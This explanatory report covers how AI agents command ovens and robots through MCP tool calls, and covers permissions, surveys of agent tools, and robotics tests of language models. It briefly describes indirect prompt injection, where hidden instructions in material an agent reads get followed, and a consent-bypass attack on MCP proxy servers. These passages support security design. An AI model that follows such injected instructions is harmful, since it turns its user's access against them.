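# How AI systems act on the physical world through programming interfaces and robot fleets

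## From a model's output to a moving machine

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot takes in text, images or sound and produces text. It doesn't control any machine directly, but it can run an oven, a robot arm or a laboratory pump if another program reads its output, treats part of it as a command and passes that command to the machine. The program usually does this through an application programming interface (API), a defined set of requests through which one program can read data from or command another program or a device. The machine carries out the command with an actuator, the part that produces a physical effect, such as a motor, valve, heater or lock.

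Researchers have built such links for some years, and an explainer from about 2024 by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes several early ones. Google's PaLM-E turned plain English into commands for robots, Microsoft used ChatGPT to combine pieces of hand-written code that controlled drones, and ChemCrow let a language model send instructions to machines that synthesise chemicals. The connecting software was fairly simple even then, but the models were the weak part because they went off track in long tasks. The MIT computer scientist Phillip Isola, in *Robot-Use Agents* (2026), argues that models are now overcoming this limit, and that every robot with an internet connection could become a tool for a general-purpose model. The robot would need only a software update that gives the model access to its sensors and actuators.

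An agent is an AI model run in a loop, in which it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. A tool is a function that the agent may call, such as "send an email" or "move the arm", with stated inputs. A system's action space is the set of all actions it can take with its tools and permissions. A model whose only tool reads the weather has a very small action space. Giving the same model tools for the oven, the front door and the car makes its action space much larger, and a wrong decision can then do more harm, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

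Until recently, each connection was custom work because model vendors had their own formats for tool calls, according to *Towards Embodied Agentic AI*, a survey of language models in robotics by Salimpour, Fu and colleagues (2025). The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024, supplies a common format. By May 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) was calling it the de facto standard in its guide *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026). The project's release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits, though such counts include repeat downloads by the same machines. An MCP server is a program that offers tools. For each tool, it publishes a name, a plain-language description and a schema, a formal list of the inputs the tool accepts. The AI application contains an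 MCP client, which fetches these details and passes them to the model.

### "Set the oven to 180 degrees"

Suppose a user types this sentence to an assistant that has access to a kitchen oven. The client has already fetched the oven's tools. Under the current rules, in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the server may shorten that list to the tools that the caller's permissions cover, so the model may never learn that a tool for starting the oven exists. If the tool is on the list, the model writes a structured call, which for an invented tool might look like this:

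```json
{"name": "set_oven", "arguments": {"temperature": 180, "unit": "C"}}
```

The model's only contribution is to write the call, though it can instead decline or ask which oven the user means. This is the earliest point at which a refusal can happen and probably the least dependable, because it depends on how the model interprets the request and the rest of the conversation.

The application around the model now holds the call as text, which has had no effect yet. The application can discard the call, or show it to the user and wait for approval. The MCP specification recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a call, so developers may leave this out. The NSA also found that a server the user has already accepted can often change what its tools do without triggering a new request for consent.

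The call next reaches the MCP server, where the specification is stricter. Servers must validate every input, control access and limit how often a client calls. A temperature of 1,800 should fail validation. The server then returns an error in plain words, and the model can correct the number and try again. A range check can miss a mix-up of units, however. If the user meant 180 degrees Fahrenheit, that is about 82 Celsius, and an oven accepts both numbers. The server can guard against this by pausing the call and sending back a question for the user, which the client must answer before the call goes through.

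The MCP server now translates the call into the oven maker's format. Home Connect, the platform for Bosch and Siemens appliances, takes ordinary web requests that identify the appliance and carry a short block of data. For an oven, the data consist of a heating programme and a "SetpointTemperature" in °C, judging by code that one owner posted in the forum thread *Home Connect Direct Binding (no cloud)*. The request also includes a token, a digital credential that the program obtained earlier, when the owner logged in on the maker's page and granted access. The maker's server checks the token and can reject the request. It may also block a program for sending several requests a minute to one device, according to Home Connect's *How it works*.

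Even a request that the maker's server accepts can fail at the oven. Home Connect ovens have a status called "remote start allowed". According to *Home Connect Binding*, the documentation for the home-automation software openHAB, software can switch this status off, but only a person at the appliance can switch it on. It can also change automatically, usually after 24 hours. Many Miele ovens work similarly, and Home Assistant's *Set a program on a Miele oven* warns users that they may first have to put the appliance into a mobile-start or remote-control mode. A thief with a valid token, or a mistaken model, therefore cannot heat a cold oven of this kind unless somebody in the house has recently enabled remote start. An open door can also prevent a programme from starting, and Home Connect has an error message for this case. A mechanism outside the AI model that keeps a machine from entering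 a dangerous state is called an interlock.

If nothing has stopped the command, the oven's own controller takes over. It switches the heating element on, compares the measured temperature with the target, and switches the element off and on to hold 180 degrees. The model takes no part in this loop, which would continue even if the model went offline.

The last step is the report back to the program, which can be wrong. Home Connect returns the web code 204 for a successful request, but that code comes from a server and may not reflect what the oven did. In a SmartThings forum thread, *Samsung Oven*, an owner describes sending commands for mode and temperature and getting the success code 200 each time, although the oven did nothing. Only the command to switch it off worked. This is one user's complaint, so it is weak evidence about Samsung ovens in general. To check whether an oven is hot,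 an agent has to read the oven's reported state, and preferably its temperature.

### Who is asking, and what they may do

When a system along this path refuses a request, it usually relies on ideas that are fifty years old. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder, describes each protected object as sitting behind a wall with one door and a guard. The guard uses authentication to establish who is asking and authorisation to decide what that party may do. For example, an airline's booking agent and boarding agent can both prove who they are, but only the boarding agent is allowed to print the passenger list.

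Web services use different error codes for invalid credentials and insufficient permission. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a server returns 401 when the token is missing, expired or invalid, and 403 when the token is valid but does not cover the action. The server that checks a token is often not the one that issued it. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, explains that an authorisation server issues the token after the user has agreed, and the server with the tools then checks that the token was meant for it and covers the request. These are usually bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them, so the check shows that the sender has the token but not how the sender got it.

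A token's scope defines which actions it permits, on which devices, where, when and how often. In practice, makers set these limits rather coarsely. Bosch Smart Home's *Cloud API Scopes* lists "monitor room climate" and "control room climate" as separate permissions. Home Connect lets a developer request one kind of access, such as monitoring, control or settings, to one appliance or to all of them, or every kind of access to one appliance. Miele lets the owner choose which appliances an app may reach. Such permissions can separate reading from acting and the oven from the dishwasher, but a limit such as "no hotter than 200 degrees" or "only while someone is at home" needs another layer of software. Saltzer and Schroeder already raised this problem, using the example of a file that its owner wants to open to others only on weekdays between nine and four.

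Four of their eight design principles matter most for machines:

- **Least privilege.** A program gets only the permissions that its task needs. This limits the damage from an accident or error, and it shortens the list of programs to examine after something has gone wrong.
- **Complete mediation.** The system checks every request for every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of designs that save time by remembering an earlier answer, because the permission may have changed since.
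- **Fail-safe defaults.** Access is off unless a rule turns it on. A mistake in such a rule tends to lock out someone legitimate, who complains. A mistake in a list of prohibitions lets someone in, and nobody may notice.
- **Separation of privilege.** Two keys in different hands are safer than one. The oven's remote-start setting is a second key of this kind, and no software holds it.

MCP follows the principles unevenly. It comes close to complete mediation, because a client has to send its token with every web request and, since July 2026, there has been no session for a server to rely on. It follows least privilege less well over time. When a server returns a 403 error, the client should request a new token that combines the missing permission with all the earlier ones, so an agent that does many different jobs tends to accumulate permissions and has no matching routine for giving them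 up. The larger weakness is that authorisation in MCP is optional. NSA reported in May 2026 that many implementations omit authentication, and the July revision left the choice with developers. NSA's example of excessive scope comes from the code-hosting site GitHub, where users of one MCP server gave its tools access to all their repositories, so a compromised tool could copy private material into public view.

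### The confused deputy

Even careful permission checks do not help when someone who lacks permission gets a program that has it to make the request. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators gave it permission to write there. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission for that directory, and the billing information was lost.

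The system had checked the request and applied its own rules correctly. The user had no right to the billing file, but the compiler did, and the request came from the compiler. Hardy argues that the compiler drew authority from two sources, its operators and its user, and had no way to specify which it was using at a given moment. The obvious fixes fail because a ban on writing to the system directory would block people with legitimate business there, and a list of sensitive files would need an update with every new file. Hardy instead proposes the capability, an unforgeable ticket that both identifies an object and permits its use. The user submits a ticket for the output file along with the request, and someone who has no ticket for the billing file cannot direct the compiler to it.

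The same thing happens between web services. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes an MCP server that connects many apps to an outside service, using one fixed identity for all of them. A user approves it once, and the browser stores a cookie that records the approval. An attacker then registers an app with the server and sends the user a link. When the user clicks it, the outside service finds the cookie and skips the consent page, and the attacker gets the user's access. The guidance requires such servers to ask for consent separately for each app. It also forbids any MCP server to accept tokens issued for another service.

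An AI agent is an unusually exposed deputy because it carries its user's tokens while it reads emails, web pages and documents that strangers wrote. Hardy's remedy helps less here than it did at Tymshare, where the compiler's code could fix in advance which ticket went with which output. In an agent, the model picks the tool and fills in the inputs, and the stranger's text reaches the model in the same stream as the user's request. Tickets still limit the damage, since an agent with no ticket for the front door cannot open it for anyone.

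### From one fixed command to the motors themselves

Unlike an oven, which has a few settings, a robot has joints that must move together many times a second. Developers must therefore decide how much of the movement to leave to the model. Salimpour and colleagues sort the existing systems into four groups.

| Type | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Translates one request into one predefined command | ros2ai, which turns a sentence into a robot-software command |
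| Interface | Calls tools in a loop, sees the results and talks with the user | ROSA, tested on a four-legged robot |
| Orchestration | Hands out tasks to several robots, skills or other agents | AutoRT, which directs a group of mobile robots with arms |
| Direct | Turns camera images and instructions into movements | Gemini Robotics, π0 |

In the first three arrangements, the model works through existing control systems. It may output "walk forward", which a control policy (a program or trained network) turns into joint movements. In Google's SayCan, the language model proposes next steps such as "pick up can", a separate trained component rates how feasible each one is from the robot's current position, and a ready-made skill carries out the best one. The division is less clear in some systems. In Code as Policies, the model writes a short Python program using permitted robot functions,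 and the system runs it. Even if these functions are few and individually harmless, a program can combine them in many ways, some of which may be harmful.

The choice between predefined commands and direct control determines where a check can go. A predefined command is a line of text that a person can read and a program can compare with a list. ROSA uses this to validate inputs and enforce constraints, and it can require human approval for critical actions. A direct system outputs a continuous stream of movements that contains nothing for a user to approve, so a check has to work on physical quantities such as speed, force or distance from a person. Readable commands can still be wrong. RAI, which also uses predefined commands, repeatedly failed because its language models made errors about physical boundaries and how objects interact.

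Isola also contrasts models that run on the robot with models that run in a data centre. Engineers slowly and deliberately fit an on-board model to one type of robot. A general model in a data centre could control many types at once through whatever interfaces their makers expose. Isola concedes that such a model is still slower and less reliable than a dedicated system, but expects both problems to shrink.

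### Where physical actions differ

MCP's error handling relies on a failed call leaving things roughly as they were. The model reads the error message, adjusts the input and tries again, which works well when a booking is rejected because its date is in the past. A robot that has knocked over a flask cannot try again from the same starting point. Some digital losses are just as final, as Tymshare found out with its billing file. A company can guard against such losses by keeping copies of its files, but no backup can undo a burn to someone's hand.

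Repeating a command can also cause errors. If a program sends "move forward one metre", the reply gets lost, and the program sends the command again, the robot moves two metres. Repeating "set the oven to 180" is harmless because the second command changes nothing. Programmers call such commands idempotent. The NSA points out that MCP does not enforce this property and that developers may overlook it.

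A one-second delay matters more for a moving machine than for a web page, because a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres in that time. The network and the model's computation both delay an agent's commands, which is a good reason to leave braking and balance to a controller on the machine. Withdrawing permission is also harder once a machine is moving. Saltzer and Schroeder asked what should happen when an owner revokes access to a file that someone is using, and saw problems both in letting the user finish and in cutting them off. An abrupt stop can be hazardous when a robot arm is holding a load in the air or a vehicle is in a traffic lane.

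Every consent page on the path to the oven is written for the account owner, who can agree to let an assistant run the oven but cannot agree on behalf of a neighbour on the other side of the wall. Similarly, a pedestrian never sees the page on which someone accepted the terms of an automated car. Tokens and scopes record only what the owner has allowed, so any protection for people nearby has to come from the machine's own limits, the company that runs it, or the law.

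## What tools AI agents have been given

An agent can only do what its tools allow, so counting tools gives a rough idea of where harm could arise. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) counted 177,436 tools that developers published on public Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein works at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

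Stein distinguishes an agent's action space from its autonomy and from the complexity of the goals it can pursue. The action space depends on the agent's tools, autonomy depends on its configuration, and goal complexity depends on the model and its memory. An assistant that asks permission before every step has the same action space as one that never asks, if both have the same tools.

The argument for monitoring tools is that the harm a model's errors and bad tendencies can do depends on the actions available to it. An agent that can only read and reason may still deceive its user, but it can't delete a database or open a valve. Reading also carries a risk, because an agent on the open web is more likely to encounter indirect prompt injection, in which an AI system reads material containing hidden instructions and follows them as if they came from its user. A web browser both exposes the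 agent to such instructions and gives it the means to carry them out.

Stein lists five changes in tools that enlarge the action space and amplify risk. The physical examples here are hypothetical.

| Change | Why it might raise the risk | Physical example |
|---|---|---|
| From perception to action | The agent can alter things as well as observe them | An agent that could only view a drone's camera can now steer the drone |
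| From constrained to unconstrained environments | Nobody can list in advance what the agent may meet or do | A robot arm moves from a fenced factory cell to a mobile base in a public building |
| From low to high stakes | Each mistake costs more | An agent that dimmed a hospital's lamps now sets its infusion pumps |
| From small-scale to widespread use | One fault can appear in many places together | A bad model update makes agents in thousands of homes switch on electric heaters in the same minute |
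| From human to AI authorship | Tools may multiply faster than people can review them | A coding agent writes a tool for a laboratory pump and leaves out the pressure limit |

Widespread use and AI authorship fit the list less well than the other items because neither necessarily changes what a single agent can do. A heating tool does the same thing in one home as in ten thousand. Widespread use is a concern because many agents run on the same few models, so a fault in one model affects every agent built on it. Stein concedes that the structural risks of mass deployment are still mostly theoretical. Human programmers also forget pressure limits, so the argument against AI authorship depends on how many tools AI writes.

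### How the study sorted the tools

Stein searched GitHub for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star, a user's mark of interest. Stein also collected servers from Smithery, an online registry of MCP servers, for a total of 73,338 candidates. Stein then used Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to help remove documentation and unrelated code, and kept only servers with clearly described tools, which left 19,388 servers. The list of tools comes from the developers' descriptions, so it may include tools that work badly or not at all.

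The same model, Claude, sorted the tools using categories from NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, a 2025 account of a workshop the US standards agency held with about 140 experts. Perception tools collect information, for example by querying a database or using a camera. Reasoning tools plan or calculate. Action tools directly change something outside the model. Claude chose a category for each tool based on its name, description and inputs. On a file server, "read_file" counts as perception and "edit_file" as action. Fourteen people with graduate degrees in machine learning also labeled samples of 100 items each, and their labels matched Claude's 81% of the time.

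Claude also labeled the tools on each server as narrow or general, giving every tool on a server the same label. A narrow tool works in a constrained environment, such as one company's API, while a general tool gives access to something open-ended, such as any website or any program on a computer. Human labels matched Claude's only 72% of the time. Agreement scored 0.3 on a scale that corrects for chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The sorting into perception, reasoning and action scored 0.7, so the figures on generality are less reliable.

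Stein rated each tool's stakes using O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Claude matched each tool to one of 12 broad fields of work, then to one of 400 smaller groups, and finally to one of 18,796 job tasks, each of which belongs to an occupation. O\*NET surveys workers about how their decisions usually affect other people or their employer's image, reputation or finances, and converts the answers into a score from 0 to 100. A tool counts as high-stakes if its occupation scores above 75 and as medium-stakes if it scores from 50 to 75.

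This measures danger indirectly, because the score is for the occupation. A tool that fills in a surgeon's paperwork could therefore get the surgeon's score. Stein found this kind of gap in medicine, where tools process images but do not authorise prescriptions. The survey question also combines harm to people with harm to a company's reputation, so the score does not separate physical injury from embarrassment to an employer.

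Stein used downloads to estimate use, and found monthly figures for 3,854 of the servers, about a fifth, on NPM and PyPI, two registries from which programmers install software. A download records an installation, after which an agent may call the tool many times or never. A coding agent that starts on a new virtual machine every day may add a download each time, while a server that its maker hosts remotely adds none. Stein also counted each installation as one use of every tool on the server. A browser server with twenty tools for clicking and typing and two for reading would therefore add ten times as much to the total for action as to the total for perception, even if the agent only read pages.

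### More acting, most of it in software

Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among servers from registered companies, they rose from 21% to 71%. *How are AI Agents used?*, a shorter summary from the UK AI Security Institute, gives the overall starting figure as 24%, which hardly changes the trend. Total downloads grew from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026.

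Of all the published tools, 51% are for perception, 36% for action and 13% for reasoning, so developers still offer more ways to read than to act. The shift toward action is in what people install, and 13 servers account for 79% of all NPM downloads. Stein attributes much of the rise to tools for browser automation and computer control, such as Microsoft's Playwright, and acknowledges that mislabeling a few popular servers could distort the results. The direction of the trend seems believable, but the 65% figure is too precise to rely on.

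General-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads over the same period, and 94% of those downloads were of tools that can act. Stein infers that agents now take potentially consequential actions in the least controlled settings, using a browser or a whole computer rather than restricted APIs.

Programming and other IT work account for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Most action tools support medium-stakes occupations such as systems administration. Finance is the exception, with more tools for high-stakes occupations than the general pattern predicts. The number of servers that can execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

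AI systems also help write the tools. Stein detected such help in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. A server counted if its project's first month contained at least one of these traces: a line crediting an AI co-author, a settings file for a coding agent, an AI account among the contributors, or a mention of an AI tool. The 62% therefore includes servers that an AI wrote entirely and servers where it may only have fixed a typo. This method doesn't detect code that a programmer pasted in from a chatbot.

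### Drones, pumps and robot arms

Stein gives steering a drone as an example of an action tool, and drone navigation appears among the existing high-stakes servers, next to medication management and tax filing. The categories taken from NIST include "physical extensions", with a robotic arm, laboratory tools in a factory setting and a robot in an open environment as examples. The study's detailed tables, however, count tools by field of work rather than by the machine they control:

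| Field of work | Servers | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Transport and logistics | 190 | 1,358 |
| Industry and agriculture | 59 | 664 |
| Energy and power systems | 19 | 199 |

These fields together have 2,221 tools, about 1.3% of the total, and each accounts for less than 1% of downloads. That number is a poor measure of how many tools move machines. A program that tracks parcels is classed under logistics but doesn't move anything, while a server for household devices could easily be classed under IT. Robots whose trained networks turn camera images directly into movements don't need to call tools.

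General tools also make the count harder to interpret. Stein points out that ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated tool, through a browser with the user's login, or through code with the right access token. An agent can likewise control a boiler or an oven through general tools if the maker runs a website or an API for owners. With a browser and the owner's password, it can turn up the heating, but the study would count the browser only as a software tool. The low share of physical tools is therefore weak evidence that agents have little ability to act on the physical world.

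Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol* documentation describes how an owner can connect an agent such as ChatGPT or Claude to this home-automation software. By default, the recommended address gives the agent every available set of tools, including any that add-ons introduce later. One set lets the agent read all devices, logs and history and "perform any action". A narrower set, called Device control, covers only the devices that the owner has exposed to the voice assistant. The owner can also restrict the recommended address to tools marked as read-only, but this option is off by default.

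These defaults conflict with the principle of least privilege. They come with some protection, since full access requires an administrator account and Claude asks permission before it calls a tool. But an owner who only wants to ask whether the garage door is shut has to change the settings to avoid giving access to the rest of the house.

### When a narrow tool is the dangerous one

For physical machines, the size of an agent's action space can be a misleading guide to how much harm the agent could do. Stein ranks general-purpose action tools as the ones that enlarge the action space most, with narrow action tools some way behind. But an agent whose only tool opens the valve on a tank of chlorine could kill people, though its action space is about as small as possible, while most of the thousands of things an agent can do with a browser are harmless.

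The five attributes can cover this case because they include both stakes and generality. But Stein doesn't offer a way to weigh one against the other, or measure harm directly. Growth in the number of tools doesn't directly measure what agents can do, either. The number of public tools grew 36-fold between January 2025 and February 2026, but an agent has only the tools that somebody connects to it, and one tool that runs arbitrary commands may do more than hundreds of narrow ones.

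Narrow tools have a safety advantage, which Stein illustrates with a tool that transfers cryptocurrency. Its purpose and risk are obvious, so a developer can decide when it needs human approval. A browser, by contrast, can download a needed file or a piece of malware with the same click. An engineer can likewise fit a lock to the chlorine valve because everyone knows what the valve does. Harm from a broad tool is harder to foresee and review, but its severity depends far more on the machine being controlled than on the tool's breadth.

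The data also omit tools that companies build for their own use and never publish, so Stein treats the results as a lower bound on what agents can do. The undercount is probably worst for tools that control physical equipment, because a company running a chemical plant, for example, has good reasons not to put its control software on GitHub.

### How often agents do things they cannot undo

Counts of actual calls avoid some of these problems. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's public API. Claude judged each call from its context. About 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a human involved in some way. The 73% is an upper bound, because Claude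 sometimes saw a human where there was none. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones.

Software engineering made up nearly half of these calls, compared with 90% of downloads in Stein's data. The two populations differ, but the gap is consistent with the suspicion that download counts overstate programmers' share of use.

A few of the calls concerned physical work. One group involved moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories, and its average risk score of 4.8 out of 10 was among the highest that Anthropic listed. Another involved responding to fire emergencies. Anthropic cannot tell whether such calls moved real containers or took place in a simulation. The analysis also leaves out activities that only a few customers carry out, and using an agent to run an unusual and dangerous machine would most likely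 be one of them. Even a rate of 0.8% amounts to about 8,000 calls in this sample.

In a later paper, *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 tools on 20 MCP servers into five classes by how far someone could reverse their effects. They put 62.1% in the safest class, which consists largely of tools that only read, and 21.5% in the least reversible class. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's 0.8%, which counts calls rather than tools, because agents may call a file reader far more often than a payment tool. The labels are provisional, and when Sufi reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, only 50.7% of the reviewed ratings matched the original labels. In nearly all the mismatches, Sufi's review put the tool in a harder-to-reverse class. The hints that servers publish about their own tools are no more reliable, since they implied a different class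 for 118 of the 481 tools that could be compared.

Waghmare and Sufi's definition of a fully reversible action may prove more useful than their percentages. It requires that a complete record of the earlier state exists, that the agent can restore that state without anyone else's help, and that no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change in the meantime. They tested recovery on files, databases and browser drafts, but the conditions also apply to machines. An agent that unlocks a front door by mistake can usually lock it again within seconds, but the action was fully reversible only if nobody walked in while the door was unlocked.

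## A chat model connected to robot bodies

Anthropic has tested how well a model can operate a machine once somebody has connected the two, which counting tools doesn't show. It reported three experiments between November 2025 and July 2026. The first two used an off-the-shelf robot dog, the Unitree Go2. The third added a humanoid, a robot arm and some toy problems, mostly in simulation.

### Eight people and a beach ball

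In August 2025, eight Anthropic researchers and engineers with little robotics experience spent a day trying to make robot dogs fetch beach balls. According to Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), four of them, chosen at random, could use Claude, while the other four had only the internet and their own knowledge. Each team first steered its dog with the manufacturer's handheld controller. The teams then had to connect a laptop to the dog's camera and lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, and write a program to steer the dog. Finally, they had to write a program that would let the dog find and fetch the ball by itself.

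The team with Claude finished seven of the eight tasks and the other team finished six. On the tasks that both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot dog. There are several ways to connect, and some of the advice online is wrong. The team without Claude believed a false claim, dropped the easiest method and made no progress until the organisers gave it a hint. Once connected, it wrote its steering program faster than the team with Claude, but its program showed only occasional still images, while its rival's had live video. Neither team got a robot dog to fetch the ball autonomously.

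Two teams on one day is a very small sample. The participants also used Claude every day at work, so working without it probably slowed them more than it would most people, and Anthropic expects a narrower gap among people less used to AI. The difficulty of connecting to the robot is more informative than the ratio of the teams' times. Until then, the effort of working out how an unfamiliar robot communicates had been an unplanned barrier that kept most people from programming one.

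There was also a near miss that day. The team with Claude told its robot dog to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, overlooking that the other team's table was less than five metres away. The event's organiser grabbed the dog and switched it off before it hit anything. The team had made an arithmetic mistake, but the command was valid. A permission to walk at that speed would have covered it, because the command didn't refer to the table.

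### The same tasks without the people

Before the first experiment, Anthropic checked whether Claude Opus 4.1, its best model at the time, could do the tasks alone, but it got stuck connecting to the robot dog. For the second phase, reported in *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave the programming tasks to the newer Claude Opus 4.7. A researcher plugged a laptop running Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, into the dog, typed the first prompt, approved commands and let the model move on to each new task.

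On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, Opus 4.7 took 9 minutes 35 seconds, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the team without it. The model repeated the tasks three times with fairly steady results, and it wrote about a tenth as much code as the team with Claude. Ilie and colleagues say that Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve its models at robotics.

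The comparison is with beginners, so it doesn't show how Opus 4.7 would do against a professional. It also leaves out the time a person needed to bring back the ball using the model's steering program. But the step that Opus 4.1 had failed at, and that had held up a team until after lunch, took Opus 4.7 minutes.

The model failed to fetch the ball. Its program moved the dog behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the start, but with too little control. People using a handheld controller had fetched it after some practice, by watching the ball drift and correcting their next push. A researcher with more experience of robots also wrote a program that fetched the ball autonomously, so the hardware could do it. None of the tasks required the model to work out how to make the dog walk, because the dog's own software already controlled that.

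In the oven example, a person who approves "set the oven to 180 degrees" knows roughly what will happen, but to approve a program that sends speeds to a robot, they have to work out where the robot will be after each command. The near miss in August was a failure to do this.

### Four ways to control a robot

In the third experiment, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, tested twelve models from several companies. The bodies included a simulated Go2 with 12 joints, a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid with 29, and a simulated Franka Panda arm with seven. The experimenters varied the control interface, meaning the kind of command that the model could give:

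- **Direct control.** The model receives sensor readings, returns a force for every joint, receives new readings and continues. For the arm, it returns seven numbers that describe a movement of the gripper, and then gets new camera images and force readings.
- **A written controller.** The model writes a Python program that converts sensor readings into motor commands. The program runs by itself, and the model can revise it after seeing what happened.
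- **A self-trained policy.** The model designs a reward, a neural network and a training schedule. The network then learns by trial and error in simulation, a method called reinforcement learning, and the model puts the result in charge of the robot.
- **A ready-made policy.** Someone else has already trained the network that moves the joints. With the dog, the model only sets the forward, sideways and turning speeds. With the arm, it supervises a policy that proposes each movement.

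The results differed enormously between interfaces:

| Interface | Legged robots | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Opus 4.6 could balance the dog but not make it stand up | 0 to 5.5% of kitchen tasks completed |
| Written controller | The best models balanced the dog for nearly two seconds; none got the humanoid up from the floor | Not tested |
| Self-trained policy | Stronger models did reasonably well at making the dog stand; all failed with the humanoid | Not tested |
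| Ready-made policy | Best score of 54 out of 100 on eleven navigation tasks with the dog | Far more tasks completed than under direct control |

The rows measure different things, so staying upright for two seconds can't be compared with finding the way through a maze. But within the arm column the task stayed the same, and most of the difference in results came from the interface. Models are also improving, most consistently at the high-level interfaces. Berman and colleagues combined most of the tests into one score, which rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model they tried.

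Some of the low-level results are weaker than they look. The experimenters reset the simulation after each failed attempt at balancing, and only a few models balanced a robot robustly on the first try. When the dog could start on its back, Opus 4.6 never got it to stand. On the toy problems, such as balancing a pendulum, newer models mostly started no better than older ones but learned more from their failures. Outside a simulator, a humanoid that learned by falling over would need repairs and might injure people standing next to it.

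### Too slow by a factor of hundreds

Direct control fails partly because a legged robot falls unless something corrects its balance many times a second. Berman and colleagues put the requirement at about one command every 12 milliseconds. Models that answered without a separate reasoning step produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. With high reasoning settings, Opus 4.6 and 4.7 typically took 15 to 60 seconds a turn.

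The experimenters therefore paused the simulated world while a model worked out its next command. Otherwise many of the tests would have measured only the delay. The scores for direct control of legged robots apply to a model with unlimited time, which it would not have when controlling a real robot dog. The models still did badly because, besides being slow, they struggled to coordinate many joints whose movements all affect one another.

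A written controller or a trained policy avoids the delay because the model does its work beforehand and an ordinary program then runs at full speed. A ready-made walking policy does for the dog what the oven's own controller does for the heating element. The delay still matters when the model directs the dog, however. A turn with one or two camera images usually took 5 to 15 seconds, and a dog walking at one metre per second covers 5 to 15 metres in that time unless it stops and waits.

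An arm bolted to a table doesn't fall over while the model computes, so the experimenters didn't pause the simulator in those tests. This makes a stationary arm the more realistic case for now. Berman and colleagues consider it already plausible in laboratory automation and light manufacturing, and they regard even modest progress with arms as relevant to safety.

### Supervising an arm that already works

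The arm's ready-made policy was MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into arm movements. At each step, MolmoAct proposed a movement as seven numbers. The language model could pass it on unchanged, edit it or replace it.

On 40 standard kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on the stove, every language model did much better supervising MolmoAct than controlling the robot directly, but worse than MolmoAct did alone. MolmoAct lost most of its performance under the older models but kept most of it under the best current ones. Mythos Preview did worse on these tasks than Opus 4.5 and 4.6 because it overrode movements that would have worked.

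The experimenters then created three new tasks in similar kitchen scenes, none of which MolmoAct could complete alone. Opus 4 and 4.1 kept following its proposals about as often as before, which suggests they had never been judging the proposals. Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 followed them much less. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 did somewhat better than MolmoAct alone, and only Mythos Preview solved a significant share of the tasks. Each model had just 36 attempts, so the ranking is uncertain. But Mythos Preview's tendency to overrule MolmoAct, which had hurt it on the familiar tasks, may well have helped it on the new ones.

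Small amounts of information also had large effects. One aid was a red cross that the model could move across the gripper camera's picture to find out which object was at that point and how far away it was. With this cursor, Mythos Preview's success rate under direct control rose from 6% to 32% on a subset of ten tasks. A compass reading helped every model steer the dog, while depth maps helped little. Stein's scheme would class the cursor and the compass as perception tools, the kind that looks least dangerous in a count, but the cursor made the model about five times as successful at moving objects without giving it any new movements.

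Poor orientation caused mishaps in trials with a real Go2. Opus 4.6 judged that a small rubbish bin was to the left of the dog's path when it was directly ahead. The dog walked into the bin, caught a leg on it and dragged the bin for a couple of metres before the researchers stopped the dog. In another trial, Grok 4.1 Fast mistook a table's reflection in a glass door for the table and sent the dog charging at the glass, but someone stopped it in time. In both cases the walking policy worked as intended, but the model had sent the dog in the wrong direction. No model managed a full loop of the office corridors. The trials were informal and too few to give an accident rate.

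### A humanoid with somebody else's balance

The models in these experiments are several versions old. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* reported a test of nine newer models on a simulated G1, the same type of humanoid that no model had got off the floor in July. According to Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, the models write and run code that directs the robot, and a separate controller keeps it balanced.

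Each model had five practice episodes per task and could keep only its own notes and code. It was then tested on ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that a conveyor delivered. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode without moving any of the packages in the way.

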